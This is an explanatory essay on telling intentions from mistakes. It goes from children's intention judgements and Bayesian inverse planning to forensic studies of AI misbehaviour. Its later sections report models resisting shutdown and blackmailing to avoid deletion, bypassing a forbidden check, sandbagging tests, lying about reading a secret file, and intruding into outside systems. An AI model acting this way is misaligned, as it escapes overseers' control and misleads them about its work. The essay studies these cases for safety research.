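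The children remembered what they had wanted. In every condition, both age groups were mostly right when asked which door they wished the ball had opened. But they made mistakes about what they had expected, similar to their mistakes about what they had intended. After lucky successes, even the five-year-olds scored only 0.37 when asked which door they had thought would open. Some of what looks like confusion about intention may therefore be young children's known difficulty with false beliefs, in this case their own earlier ones.

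Liao and colleagues think that lucky successes are especially hard because children, like adults, tend to credit good results to their own efforts. They argue that if children simply went by their wishes, both mixed cases should be equally hard. A simpler explanation may be that some children go by which door opened and others by whether they got the sticker. Only the children who go by the sticker would then get unrewarded successes wrong, while both groups would get lucky successes wrong. Failed attempts could help decide between these explanations, because children who go by which door opened would get those wrong too, but the children who saw the mixed cases never saw a failed attempt. The difference between the two mixed cases was also not significant in the second experiment.

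### What the agent did not know she was doing

In the prize games, the child intends one result and gets another. An action can also turn out as planned but have a feature the agent didn't know about, as when Oedipus married a woman who was his mother. Kamawar and Olson (2011) tested whether children understand this with a story about Mark, who sees a police officer drop his keys and gives them back. The officer is Cathy's father, but Mark doesn't know that. Asked whether Mark meant to give the keys to Cathy's father, four-year-olds tended to say yes, six-year-olds were at chance, and only children of eight or older reliably said no.

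Proft and colleagues suspected that younger children might do better if the answer mattered to them. In their experiment, five- and six-year-olds and a puppet each chose four wooden animals for a farm. The experimenter then brought out another game, in which every animal was either a "Blicket", which made the players lose a sticker, or a harmless "Zicket". For each animal, she asked whether the child or the puppet had known that it was a Blicket or a Zicket, and whether they had chosen one intentionally. The German word she used for "intentionally" is closer to the everyday "on purpose".

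The right answer to both questions was always "no", so a child who said "no" to everything would have got full marks. Proft and colleagues therefore told other children about the Blickets before they chose, so they knew what they were taking. The animals and the loss of stickers were the same. These children said "no" less often, so the children were taking account of what the player had known.

Someone who knows about a side effect may or may not intend it. A child who takes the cow knowing that it is a Blicket may want a Blicket, or she may like cows and put up with losing the sticker. So Proft and colleagues treated the right answer about intention as unclear when the players knew in advance. As they had expected, advance knowledge changed answers about intention less than answers about knowledge.

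Overall, the five- and six-year-olds did about as well as adults, but they judged their own choices more reliably than the puppet's. When the puppet had picked a harmless Zicket, their answers did not differ significantly from guessing. Four-year-olds played a simpler version with "Winners" and "Losers". They correctly said that neither they nor the puppet had known which animals were which, but their answers about intention were no better than chance. Most of them had passed the false-belief task.

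In *Children's Developing Understanding of the Subjectivity of Intentions*, Schünemann, Proft and Rakoczy (2021) made the agent mistaken rather than merely ignorant. Say a character sees a pen go into one box and a ball into another. While she is away, someone moves the pen into the box with the ball. She comes back wanting the ball and takes that box. She now has the pen too, although she thinks it is in the other box. The question is whether she took the pen intentionally.

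All 24 adults who answered questions of this kind said no. Children aged three to five did worse than chance. Of 33 four-year-olds, 23 got all four questions wrong. Six- and seven-year-olds were not reliably better than chance, but 14 of the 17 eight-year-olds got everything right. When the experimenter first asked where the character believed the object was, and corrected any wrong answers, six-year-olds succeeded too, but four- and five-year-olds still did no better than chance.

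Understanding false beliefs seems to be necessary for judging intentions, but not sufficient. Among children aged three to seven who had answered every false-belief question correctly, the older ones were better at judging intentions, while age made no difference among the other children. Schünemann and colleagues tested whether vocabulary, working memory or self-control explained the improvement with age, but none of them did.

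There are two reasons for caution. The correct answer about intention was "no" every time, so young children who tend to agree with adults would fail regardless of what they understood. The question is also ambiguous. The character intentionally took what was in the box, and the pen was in it, so in one sense she intentionally took the pen. Adults find the other reading obvious, but children may not.

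### The pirate and the wind

Blomberg, Lonquich and colleagues, in *Children's understanding of the subjectivity of intentions*, avoided both problems by reversing the question. They told children aged four to seven about a little pirate who collects treasure. He sees a coin on one island, but while he is away another pirate moves it to a second island. He comes back, a storm starts, and he ends up on one of the two islands. The child has to say whether he went there himself or the wind blew him there.

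If the pirate lands on the island that now has the coin, the answer should be that the wind took him there, because he thinks the coin is on the other island. In the first study, four-year-olds were right only 29% of the time when the coin had moved, well below the 50% expected from guessing. They tended to say the pirate had gone to the better island himself, as if he must have intended the best result for him. Seven-year-olds were right 87% of the time.

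The second study used a simpler story and added true-belief controls in which the pirate watched the treasure move. Four-year-olds gave the right answer 85% of the time when he had seen it move and 48% when he had not. For seven-year-olds, the figures were 93% and 80%. The controls show that the four-year-olds could follow the story and tell sailing from drifting, so their trouble came specifically from the pirate's false belief. The experimenter had asked them where he thought the treasure was and corrected them if they were wrong, so they knew what he believed but did not use it to work out where he meant to go.

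The results fit earlier findings that children start to manage such problems at about five or six, and make it less likely that those findings were due to confusing questions.

Children in the second study also did better when the pirate landed on the island he wasn't heading for. They were right 83% of the time, compared with 69% when he reached the island where he thought the treasure was. Blomberg and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the first case is clearer. If the pirate is behaving sensibly, only the wind could have taken him to the island he wasn't heading for. But if he lands on the island he was heading for, he may have sailed there, or the storm may have blown him there.

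## Why can different goals produce the same behaviour?

The children who judged the pirate knew what he wanted and where he thought it was. The detective outside Mara's kitchen has to work out from her actions what she wants and what she believes about the jars.

### Reasoning back from an action

What people do depends on their goals, their beliefs and how reliably they carry out their plans, and a change in one can cancel out a change in another. Mara will take the left jar if she wants sugar and knows it is there, but also if she wants salt and wrongly believes the salt is there.

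Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives a way to reason from the action back to the goal. The observer starts with a prior, which is how likely he thought each goal was before he saw anything. He multiplies it by the chance that someone with that goal would act as she did, and compares the results for the different goals:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(goal) × P(action | goal)

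The stroke means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the difficult one, because a goal does not produce an action without beliefs. If her beliefs don't depend on her goal, the observer has to add up the possibilities:

P(action | goal) = sum over beliefs of P(belief) × P(action | goal, belief)

Skill enters through P(action | goal, belief), since a clumsy agent often does something other than what she set out to do.

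### Mara's soup in numbers

Suppose the detective thinks there is an 80% chance that Mara wants salt in her soup and a 20% chance that she wants sugar. There is a 10% chance that she has the two jars mixed up. Each time she reaches for a jar, there is a 5% chance that she slips and takes the other one. These chances are independent.

Sugar can then get into the soup in four ways:

| What happened | Chance | Share of the total |
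|---|---|---|
| She wants sugar, knows the jars and doesn't slip | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.171 | 60.2% |
| She wants sugar, has the jars swapped and slips | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001 | 0.4% |
| She wants salt, knows the jars and slips | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.036 | 12.7% |
| She wants salt, has the jars swapped and doesn't slip | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.076 | 26.8% |

The total is 0.284, and the two cases where she wants sugar make up 0.172 of it. After one sugared soup, the probability that she wanted sugar is therefore 0.172 ÷ 0.284, or about 61%, which is three times what it was before. If she wanted salt, a false belief is about twice as likely as a slip.

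The next evening Mara makes soup again and takes the sugar again. Suppose her goal hasn't changed and she hasn't tasted the first soup, so she has learnt nothing about the jars. The chance of two slips is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the chance of none is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025.

- Wants sugar: 0.2 × (0.9 × 0.9025 + 0.1 × 0.0025) = 0.1625
- Wants salt: 0.8 × (0.9 × 0.0025 + 0.1 × 0.9025) = 0.0740

After the second soup, the probability that she wants sugar is 0.1625 ÷ 0.2365, or about 69%. The probability that she wants salt, knows the jars and keeps slipping has fallen from 12.7% to 0.8%. But the probability that she wants salt and has the jars swapped has risen from 26.8% to 30.5%.

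Watching Mara make more soups hardly helps to show what she wants. Over many evenings, the probability of any explanation that needs a slip every time shrinks towards zero, which leaves two explanations. Either she wants sugar and knows which jar is which, with a starting probability of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, or she wants salt and mistakes each jar for the other, with a starting probability of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Under both, she has a 95% chance of taking the sugar every evening, so we can't tell them apart by watching for longer. The probability that she wants sugar approaches 0.18 ÷ 0.26, or 69.2%, but never passes it.

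The detective might miss this if he treated each evening's error as independent of the others. From the table, he could calculate that if Mara wants salt, she has a 14% chance of taking sugar on any one evening. If he then multiplied the probabilities for each evening together, he would be 90% sure after two soups that she wanted sugar, and 98% sure after three. This would be a mistake, because someone who is wrong about the jars today will probably still be wrong tomorrow.

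Now suppose somebody puts correct labels on the jars before the second evening, and Mara reads them. Whatever she believed before, she now knows which jar is which, so only a slip can make her take the wrong one. If she takes the sugar again, the figures from the first evening change as follows:

- Wants sugar: 0.172 × 0.95 = 0.1634
- Wants salt: 0.112 × 0.05 = 0.0056

This makes the probability that she wants sugar 0.1634 ÷ 0.1690, or about 97%. If she takes the salt instead, it drops to about 7%.

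Labelling the jars is a counterfactual test, which changes one feature of a situation to see whether behaviour changes as a suspected goal or belief predicts. Repetition can rule out a slip, but ruling out a mistaken belief requires correcting it. The test is less conclusive if the correction might fail. If there is a 10% chance that Mara doesn't look at the labels because she thinks she already knows the jars, a second sugared soup makes it only 93% likely that she wants sugar.

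### Inverse planning

In 2009 the cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum used this kind of reasoning to explain how people understand one another. A planner starts with a goal and works out which actions will achieve it. On their theory, which they called inverse planning, an observer works backwards from actions to goals. He imagines how a rational agent would pursue each possible goal, and uses Bayes' rule to compare these predictions with what he sees.

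Real agents do not always choose the best action, so these models include some randomness. As Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) explain in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, the usual rule makes an action more likely the more reward the agent can expect from it:

P(action) ∝ exp(α × expected reward)

If α is large, the agent nearly always takes the best action, and if it is zero, she chooses at random. This rule accounts for slips, but other mistakes are not random. Someone who leaves home without her keys may carry out every step of her plan correctly and still be locked out.

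Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2020) therefore modelled agents that plan only a few steps ahead, carry out those steps and then plan again. Alanqary and colleagues added two other kinds of mistake to this model. The agent can temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, and it can carry out an action that was not in its plan. They then tested whether people make allowances for the same mistakes.

In one experiment, people watched an agent move through a maze towards one of three coloured gems. Locked doors blocked the way to some of them, and each key worked only once. In one scene, the agent used a key on the first door on the way to the red gem without collecting the other keys, and got stuck at the next door. As soon as the agent opened the first door, people recognised that it wanted the red gem, although they could see it would never get there.

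A model that allowed only for random errors shifted its estimate of the goal towards the yellow gem at the same moment, because that was the only gem the agent could still reach without a key. In effect, the model treated the result of a bad plan as the agent's goal. The estimates from the model that allowed for short-sighted planning matched those of the human observers.

In the other experiment, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it spelled "paer", people concluded it was trying to spell "pear". The simpler model favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

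Across all the scenes, the correlation between the full model's judgements and the average human judgement was 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 with the blocks, where 1 would be perfect agreement. After exclusions, the averages came from 18 people for the maze and 27 for the blocks. Simpler models did slightly better than the full model when the agent's only mistakes were in carrying out its plan. People could infer the right goal without knowing what had gone wrong. In the block game they noticed 70% of mistakes, but they correctly identified errors of execution only 20% of the time.

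The conditions were favourable to the models. The list of possible goals was short and known in advance, and the researchers tuned the models to fit the same human judgements they were trying to explain. They also assumed that the agent and the observer had the same beliefs about the world. The agent could misspell a word or waste a key, but it could not be wrong about what was in a jar. Other researchers have built models of false belief, and Mara's case shows why an observer needs to allow for both kinds of error.

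### Looking for a reward that fits

Computer scientists met the same problem when they tried to teach machines what people want. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or action. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with somebody's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for this in 2000.

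More than one reward function always fits an agent's behaviour. For instance, a reward function that gives every outcome the same reward is compatible with all behaviour, because anything the agent does is as good as anything else. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe two familiar versions of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. One is harmless, because doubling all the rewards, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change what the agent should prefer.

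The other version matters more, but an observer can resolve it. Mara may always take the left jar because she wants sugar, or because that jar is closer. The detective can find out which by watching what she does after she has seen somebody swap the jars. In general, watching an agent in enough different environments can distinguish reward functions that produce the same behaviour in one of them. But this works only if the agent always does what she judges best.

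### Why the simplest explanation isn't enough

Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns her wants into behaviour, so it includes her false beliefs, her biases and her lapses of planning. Her policy π, which specifies what she does in every situation, is the result:

p(R) = π

The observer sees only the policy π and has to recover both the planner p and the reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Their proof uses a planner that produces the same policy whatever the person wants. So even if the detective knew what Mara would do in every possible kitchen, he could still attribute any goal to her if he also attributed a strange enough planner.

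The obvious reply is that he should not be willing to. Scientists reject strange explanations all the time by preferring simpler ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising claim is that this doesn't help. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and then consider three absurd explanations of a person's behaviour:

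- She wants nothing in particular, and her planner produces this behaviour regardless.
- Her planner takes whatever action is most rewarding at that moment, and she finds it rewarding to do exactly what she does.
- Her planner takes whatever action is least rewarding at that moment, and she dislikes doing exactly what she does.

Any explanation that fits her behaviour must contain enough information to generate that behaviour, so it cannot be much simpler than a description of the behaviour. Each of the three absurd explanations is that description plus a few lines of code, so all three are among the simplest explanations available.

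A realistic explanation of someone's behaviour has to describe their goals and biases, including how strong each bias is in different situations. For example, people offer different prices for the same goods after thinking about irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these details make a realistic explanation more complex than the absurd ones, but they present this step as a conjecture.

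They also show that reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program barely longer, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer the original pair. For example, a cook who wants salt and acts sensibly to get it behaves exactly like a cook who hates salt and reliably acts against her own preferences.

The labelled jars don't solve this problem, because the detective's 97% confidence depended on his assumption that Mara slips only 5% of the time. If he had assumed that her hand goes to the wrong jar 95% of the time, the same two soups would have made him 99.8% sure that she wanted salt. No amount of watching her choose between jars could correct that assumption, because he needs it to interpret each choice.

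Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which goals are plausible. People often agree about who is being irrational, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions. The practical task is therefore to find a small set of assumptions that is enough to work with. Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is no reason for despair. The result depends on which programming languages count as reasonable for measuring simplicity. It also covers only behaviour, and leaves open what one might learn by examining the brain or program that produces the behaviour.

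### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider the reverse problem of how well an observer who knows what an AI system is trying to achieve can predict its actions in a new situation.

They make four main assumptions. The system behaves as if it had a model of the world, including what causes what. It chooses the action that this model predicts will bring the most success. The observer can see and measure what counts as success. Finally, the model is right about the effects of the system's decisions in the environment where the observer has watched the system, a condition they call grounding.

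In their example, an AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for patients with a disease. It knows exactly how well each treatment works in the population it was trained on. In 40% of these patients, blood pressure is naturally at a certain level. All of this group do well on treatment 1, but only half do well on treatment 0. The question is which treatment the system will choose for patients who all take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at that level.

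Nothing has changed for the 40% who would be at that level anyway, but nobody has seen what happens to the other 60% when a drug puts them there. Treatment 1 may therefore succeed in 40% to 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 in 20% to 80%. The system's estimate of how much better treatment 1 is can range from 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

Bellot and colleagues express the lower limit using only quantities that the observer can measure:

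Lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 = P₁(Z = 1, Y = 1) + P₀(Z = 1, Y = 0) − 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4

Z = 1 means that the patient's blood pressure is at the level in question, and Y is 1 if the patient does well and 0 if not. P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities under treatments 1 and 0. Treatment 1's possible advantage over treatment 0 ranges from below zero to above it, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that agree on everything the observer has seen but favour different treatments for the new patients. If the lowest possible advantage had been above zero, the observer could have ruled out treatment 0.

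A surprising choice does not by itself show that a system's goal has changed. Suppose doctors expected the system to choose treatment 1, and it chooses treatment 0. It may no longer be trying to help the patients, but a system with the goal they intended would make the same choice if it had the other model of the world. The doctors could not have told from its record which model it had.

Watching the system in more environments can narrow the range. But if the observer knows only that some part of the environment will change, and not how, he can't rule out any decision. The range also widens if the system is pursuing a stand-in for the intended goal, such as its own measure of health. If that measure agrees with the real one at least 90% of the time when a patient is doing well, the lower limit in the example falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related,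 it falls to −1, which rules nothing out.

Behaviour reveals even less about some beliefs. Bellot and colleagues prove that behaviour alone cannot show whether a system believes its decisions are fair, meaning it would expect the same result for a person if they had belonged to a different group. Behaviour does give some information about how much harm a system believes it is causing.

These worst-case limits show which models of the world the observer cannot exclude, but not how likely each one is. The detective could estimate the probability of Mara's goal because he started with a 10% chance that she had the jars swapped. An observer with similar knowledge about an AI system could also go beyond the limits by estimating probabilities, but his conclusions would depend on the probabilities he started with, as the detective's do.

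### Consistent errors and inconsistent ones

It is tempting to think that consistency reveals a goal. If an agent fails in a different way each time, it seems confused, while an agent that keeps producing the same unwanted result seems to be aiming at it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this contrast to study how AI models fail. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the errors into two parts:

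Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average result and the right one, and variance measures how much the results scatter around their average. If a model keeps choosing the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, its error is mostly bias, but if it chooses a different answer each time, the error is mostly variance. Hägele and colleagues interpret failures dominated by bias as "consistent pursuit of the wrong objective" and compare those dominated by variance to industrial accidents.

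Mara's soups show what the division can and cannot detect. Suppose the restaurant's owner wants salt, and we count a salted soup as 0 and a sugared one as 1. With a 5% chance of a slip each evening, the results over many evenings would be:

| | Average result | Bias² | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara wants salt and knows the jars | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 95% |
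| Mara wants salt but has the jars swapped | 0.95 | 0.9025 | 0.0475 | 5% |
| Mara wants sugar and knows the jars | 0.95 | 0.9025 | 0.0475 | 5% |

The measure clearly separates occasional slips from the other two cases, but it gives identical results for a cook with a false belief and a cook with a different goal. Like repetition in the earlier calculation, bias therefore makes slips an unlikely explanation but does not help rule out false beliefs.

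Low bias does not guarantee a good goal either. If Mara wanted to spoil the soup but spoiled it only on a random 5% of evenings to avoid getting caught, her results would match the first row of the table.

The models in the study were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all available by the summer of 2025. They answered science and general-knowledge questions, fixed faults in software and responded to questions about safety. The clearest finding was that variance accounted for a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to take longer, but the pattern also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions, but equally or slightly less consistent on the hardest ones.

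None of this shows what the models were aiming at when they were consistently wrong. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a science question 30 times may have learnt something false, or may be unable to work out the answer. The forum writer RobertM makes this objection in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, which distinguishes between bias caused by a lack of ability and bias caused by a lack of "propensity".

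His example is an experiment in which researchers trained small models to imitate, step by step, a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. The smaller models ended up further from that point, but there is no reason to think they were trying to reach a different one.

Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, replied that he found the distinction confusing, because a propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, and a lack of ability can produce one. He asked whether RobertM meant "intention" instead. This is a fair complaint about the word, since Mara does tend to put sugar in soup if she has mixed up the jars. But it doesn't answer the objection, because labelling the jars would remove that tendency but not a wish for sweet soup.

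Sohl-Dickstein also argued that a model with a hidden goal would fit the framework well, because it would consistently produce a result that nobody else wanted. That may be true of many hidden goals, but bias doesn't show that a model has a hidden goal, because a consistent false belief also produces bias.

Hägele and colleagues accepted some of the criticism. In a reply below the critique, they conceded that "coherence", their word for consistency in errors, had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. In their revised summary, they also say they can measure bias only where there is a well-defined target, such as a correct answer or a test that software should pass. They say this limits what the method can establish about open-ended goals and hidden objectives.

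The paper divides bias further into two parts. The first is the distance between what the model does on average and what its training rewarded. The second is the distance between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. This division helps to show whether the developers rewarded the wrong thing, but the first part still combines false beliefs, lack of ability and different goals.

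A forum post, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, proposes a way to separate some of these. When a model fails, the experimenter would repeat the task but restate the relevant information just before the model decides. If the model then behaves properly, it had presumably lost track of that information. For other failures, the experimenter would give the model a way to ask for more information before acting. The post attributes any failures that remain after both changes to a fault in the model's values.

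The author has not run these tests, and the final step of the argument is too strong. A model might have the right information and still misinterpret it, just as Mara might read the labels and think they were on the wrong jars.

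## Did the AI mean to do it, or did it make a mistake?

Developers face the detective's problem whenever an AI system does something they did not want. In an experiment published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past the coin and continued to the end, still dodging obstacles competently.

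As long as the coin was at the end of the level, an agent that aimed for the coin would have made the same moves as one that aimed for the end, so success in training couldn't show which goal the agent had learnt. Moving the coin showed that it was aiming for the end. A lack of skill can't explain the result, because the agent still ran and jumped well. Like the cook who sweetens the soup on purpose, it did what it was aiming to do, even though it failed by someone else's standard.

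The CoinRun agent could not know what its designers wanted. Today's AI models can follow instructions in plain language, and they often write out their reasoning before they act. So when one does something harmful, developers can ask whether it knew they would object.

### What counts as a mistake

Suppose a company finds that an AI model has deleted the code that monitors its actions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that the right response depends on why the model did it. If it was only trying to make a program run faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. But a model that wanted to escape monitoring would look for a way around the filter, so the company would need stronger and more expensive protection.

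Researchers call this kind of investigation "model forensics". They distinguish between two kinds of bad action, using terms from Rohin Shah and colleagues:

- **Misalignment:** the AI system knew that the action went against what the user intended, and did it anyway.
- **Mistake:** the AI system caused harm without realising it.

"Mistake" here covers Mara's false belief about the jars, her slip, and harm that a model causes because a task is too hard for it.

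Both definitions depend on what the system knew, not on what it wanted. If the CoinRun agent had done any harm, that would count as a mistake, even though the harm would have come from the goal it had learnt. The definitions also don't cover a system that has good reason to suspect it is doing harm and carries on without checking. Such a system doesn't know that it is violating anyone's intent, but it is hardly unaware of the possibility either.

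### Reading the reasoning, then testing it

*Model Incrimination*, a research paper on these methods, describes a two-step protocol. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, to form hypotheses about why it acted as it did. They then run counterfactual tests of each hypothesis by changing the model's instructions or surroundings. Since nobody knows the true motive, the researchers look for several independent experiments that support the same explanation.

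In one experiment, models working through maths problems disabled a mechanism that was about to shut them down, even when their instructions told them to allow it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found that what looked like self-preservation was confusion about whether to finish the problems or comply with the shutdown. The models stopped resisting when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority, even if they also read that their operators would wipe and replace them. A model trying to survive should have resisted more after reading this.

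Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) describe this result more cautiously in *Position*, saying that unclear instructions and incentives to finish the task account for much of the behaviour. More broadly, they criticise researchers for often claiming to have found self-preservation or deception without running control experiments that could rule out simpler explanations.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation, though some explanations are better established than others. In one, Hopman and colleagues studied models that blackmailed people who were about to delete them. One sentence in the instructions told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Without that sentence, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. The sentence evidently encouraged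 the blackmail, but it doesn't explain the remaining 18%.

In another case, Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had to write a prompt that would make an older model better at maths. It had some practice problems to test the prompt on, and it often copied their answers into the prompt. When the researchers made it write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped. They concluded that the original behaviour was poor judgement rather than cheating. But a model that knew it was cheating might also stop if it had to keep a record that somebody could read.

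### A model that avoids work

The researchers examined Kimi K2 Thinking more closely in a programming task. The model had to add an automatic check to a software library and then save its changes. The library already contained many errors of the kind the check detects, so the check blocked the changes. The model could either fix all the errors or bypass the check, but its instructions did not allow bypassing it. It did so anyway in 13% of runs. Its reasoning often included remarks like "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work".

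These remarks suggested laziness, but the model might also have misunderstood what it was supposed to do. The researchers worked out what each explanation predicted:

| Hypothesis | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model is avoiding work | With fewer errors to fix, it uses fewer workarounds | Workarounds fell steadily |
| The model wrongly thinks it should leave the errors alone | Asked about the task from the outside, it sometimes says to leave them | It never did |
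| The model knows the user would object | After a workaround, it more often chooses a narrow review that would miss what it did | It did not |

The first result supports laziness but doesn't prove it. A model might sincerely think that fixing ten errors is part of its job but fixing a thousand is someone else's responsibility, and it would then also use fewer workarounds when there were fewer errors. The second test is meant to rule out such misunderstandings, but it assumes that a model judges a task the same way from the outside as it does while working on it.

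Another experiment casts doubt on that assumption. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues had Kimi K2 Thinking guess a secret number using hints that were right only 70% of the time. The model sometimes found the file that contained the number and read it. When asked afterwards whether its solution was legitimate, it said yes in 16 of 20 runs. When the researchers showed it a record of the same behaviour and asked it to judge as an outside observer, it never said yes.

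They infer that the model could see what was wrong with its solution and had talked itself into accepting it. They also told the model that they had no record of the test and asked it to explain its answer. In 4 of 20 runs, it made up a story about searching for the number properly. As they point out, this shows only that the model treated its behaviour as something to hide once questioned. It may not have considered that behaviour deceptive when it opened the file.

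The third test of laziness has a different weakness, because a model that knew the user would object might still not bother to hide its workaround, or might be unwilling to go that far. It might also not realise that the choice of review mattered, or suspect that the choice was a test. The researchers therefore conclude that the laziness is real but that they have found no substantial evidence of misalignment, though they say they could easily be wrong.

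### Several motives at once

Singh and colleagues also investigated a case with too many plausible motives, unlike the programming task, where the question was whether one suspected motive was real. They asked Kimi K2.5, a later model in the same family, to improve an email asking investors for money. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client, a government agency in Myanmar, used the product for surveillance of ethnic minorities. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning about this to the email.

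The researchers first checked that the surveillance caused the warning. When they replaced the legal review with a harmless document, the model never added a warning. They then removed possible reasons for the warning one at a time. Removing the material about human rights and the surveillance of people lowered the warning rate from 65% to 35%. Making it clear that the company was acting legally lowered the rate by only about 10 percentage points, as did making it clear that investors would not lose money. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed all the main reasons together.

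Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but it noticeably lowered the rate once several other reasons were gone. An investigator who tested each factor separately would have concluded that the country was irrelevant.

How often the model disclosed the surveillance also depended on who would read the email. It did so in 88% of emails to the company's board, but only 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. This suggests it mattered whether the reader had money at stake. If the model had mainly wanted the authorities or the public to know, the rates for the regulator and the reporter should have been among the highest.

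The model's explanations were a poor guide to what drove its behaviour. When it had to justify its changes to the email, it mentioned protecting investors 97% of the time and legal duties 96%, compared with 84% for ethical concerns and 72% for human rights. Yet removing the human rights material had by far the largest effect. The model did rank human rights first when the researchers gave it five motives to put in order. But when they asked why it had wanted to tell the investor in particular, it chose protecting the recipient in all 70 runs. The last two answers are compatible, because the model may have spoken up out of concern for human rights and chosen whom to tell out of concern for the investor.

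Researchers can also test whether a model's written reasoning affects what it does. In another of their experiments, the model DeepSeek R1 found a note, apparently from an earlier copy of itself, admitting to having tampered with a test. When asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 often said no. The researchers then had R1 write its reasoning again, and they rejected any sentence about the note coming from an earlier copy. Its rate of deception fell from 46.9% to 33.0%, so those sentences had some effect, but most of the deception occurred without them.

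### The dispute over o3

Researchers sometimes disagree about whether a counterfactual test has ruled anything out. One such dispute is about sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test.

In the version that Singh and colleagues studied, a model takes an arithmetic test. The instructions say that the testers want to find out whether they can deploy the model, meaning release it for use. A document then says that they will not deploy a model that scores above 50%, and will train it to forget arithmetic. R1 can answer nearly all the questions, but scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. OpenAI's o3 did so in about 32%.

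R1's reasoning suggested an innocent explanation, since the model often took the two statements together to mean that the testers wanted it to score low enough to be deployable. The researchers therefore removed the opening statement about deployment and made the document less likely to be read as an instruction. For example, they moved the part about consequences into a list of past changes to the document, with a note that the policy still applied. R1's rate of low scores fell to 4.2%, about the rate expected from honest errors, and o3's fell to zero. The researchers concluded that confusion fully explained the sandbagging in both models.

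A researcher who had worked on an earlier study of o3 objected. That study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), had found that confusion about instructions was not enough to explain o3's sandbagging, and that o3 seemed to be acting at least partly to avoid the consequences. One piece of evidence was that o3 stopped only gradually as the instructions against sandbagging became more explicit.

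Both hypotheses predict that o3's sandbagging will decline step by step as the instructions get clearer. If o3 is confused about what the testers want, each clearer instruction makes the right answer more obvious. If it wants to avoid losing its abilities, each clearer instruction gives it a stronger reason to obey despite that wish. So we can't tell from the decline which hypothesis is true.

The earlier study's second piece of evidence was that the model sandbagged when a high score would make it lose deployment or its knowledge, but not when the consequence was unrelated. The critics replied that confusion could explain this too, because only a consequence for deployment conflicts with an opening statement about deployment. The objector then produced results from versions without that statement. In many of them, o3 still sandbagged when the consequences concerned the model itself, but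 not significantly when they were unrelated. The critics accepted that this answered their point. They also withdrew the claim that confusion fully explained o3's behaviour, and described that explanation as consistent with the evidence but far from conclusive. They had never been able to read o3's full chain of thought.

The critics still thought it significant that their changes had stopped the sandbagging in their own version of the test. The objector replied that some combination of changes can almost always make bad behaviour disappear, and then someone can say the model was only confused. This reply is a little unfair, because the critics had designed their changes to remove one specific confusion in R1 and then applied them to o3 without searching for ones that worked.

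But the result is weaker than it looks because, as in the funding email, two causes can depend on each other. If o3 sandbags only when it wants to avoid the consequences and can also read the instructions as permission, removing the apparent permission will stop the sandbagging completely, even though the wish remains. The changes may also have made the consequences less noticeable, which would affect both a model that cared about them and one that was confused.

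### What the models believed during real intrusions

In 2026 the same questions arose about harm outside the laboratory. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a fictional target and stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet accessible.

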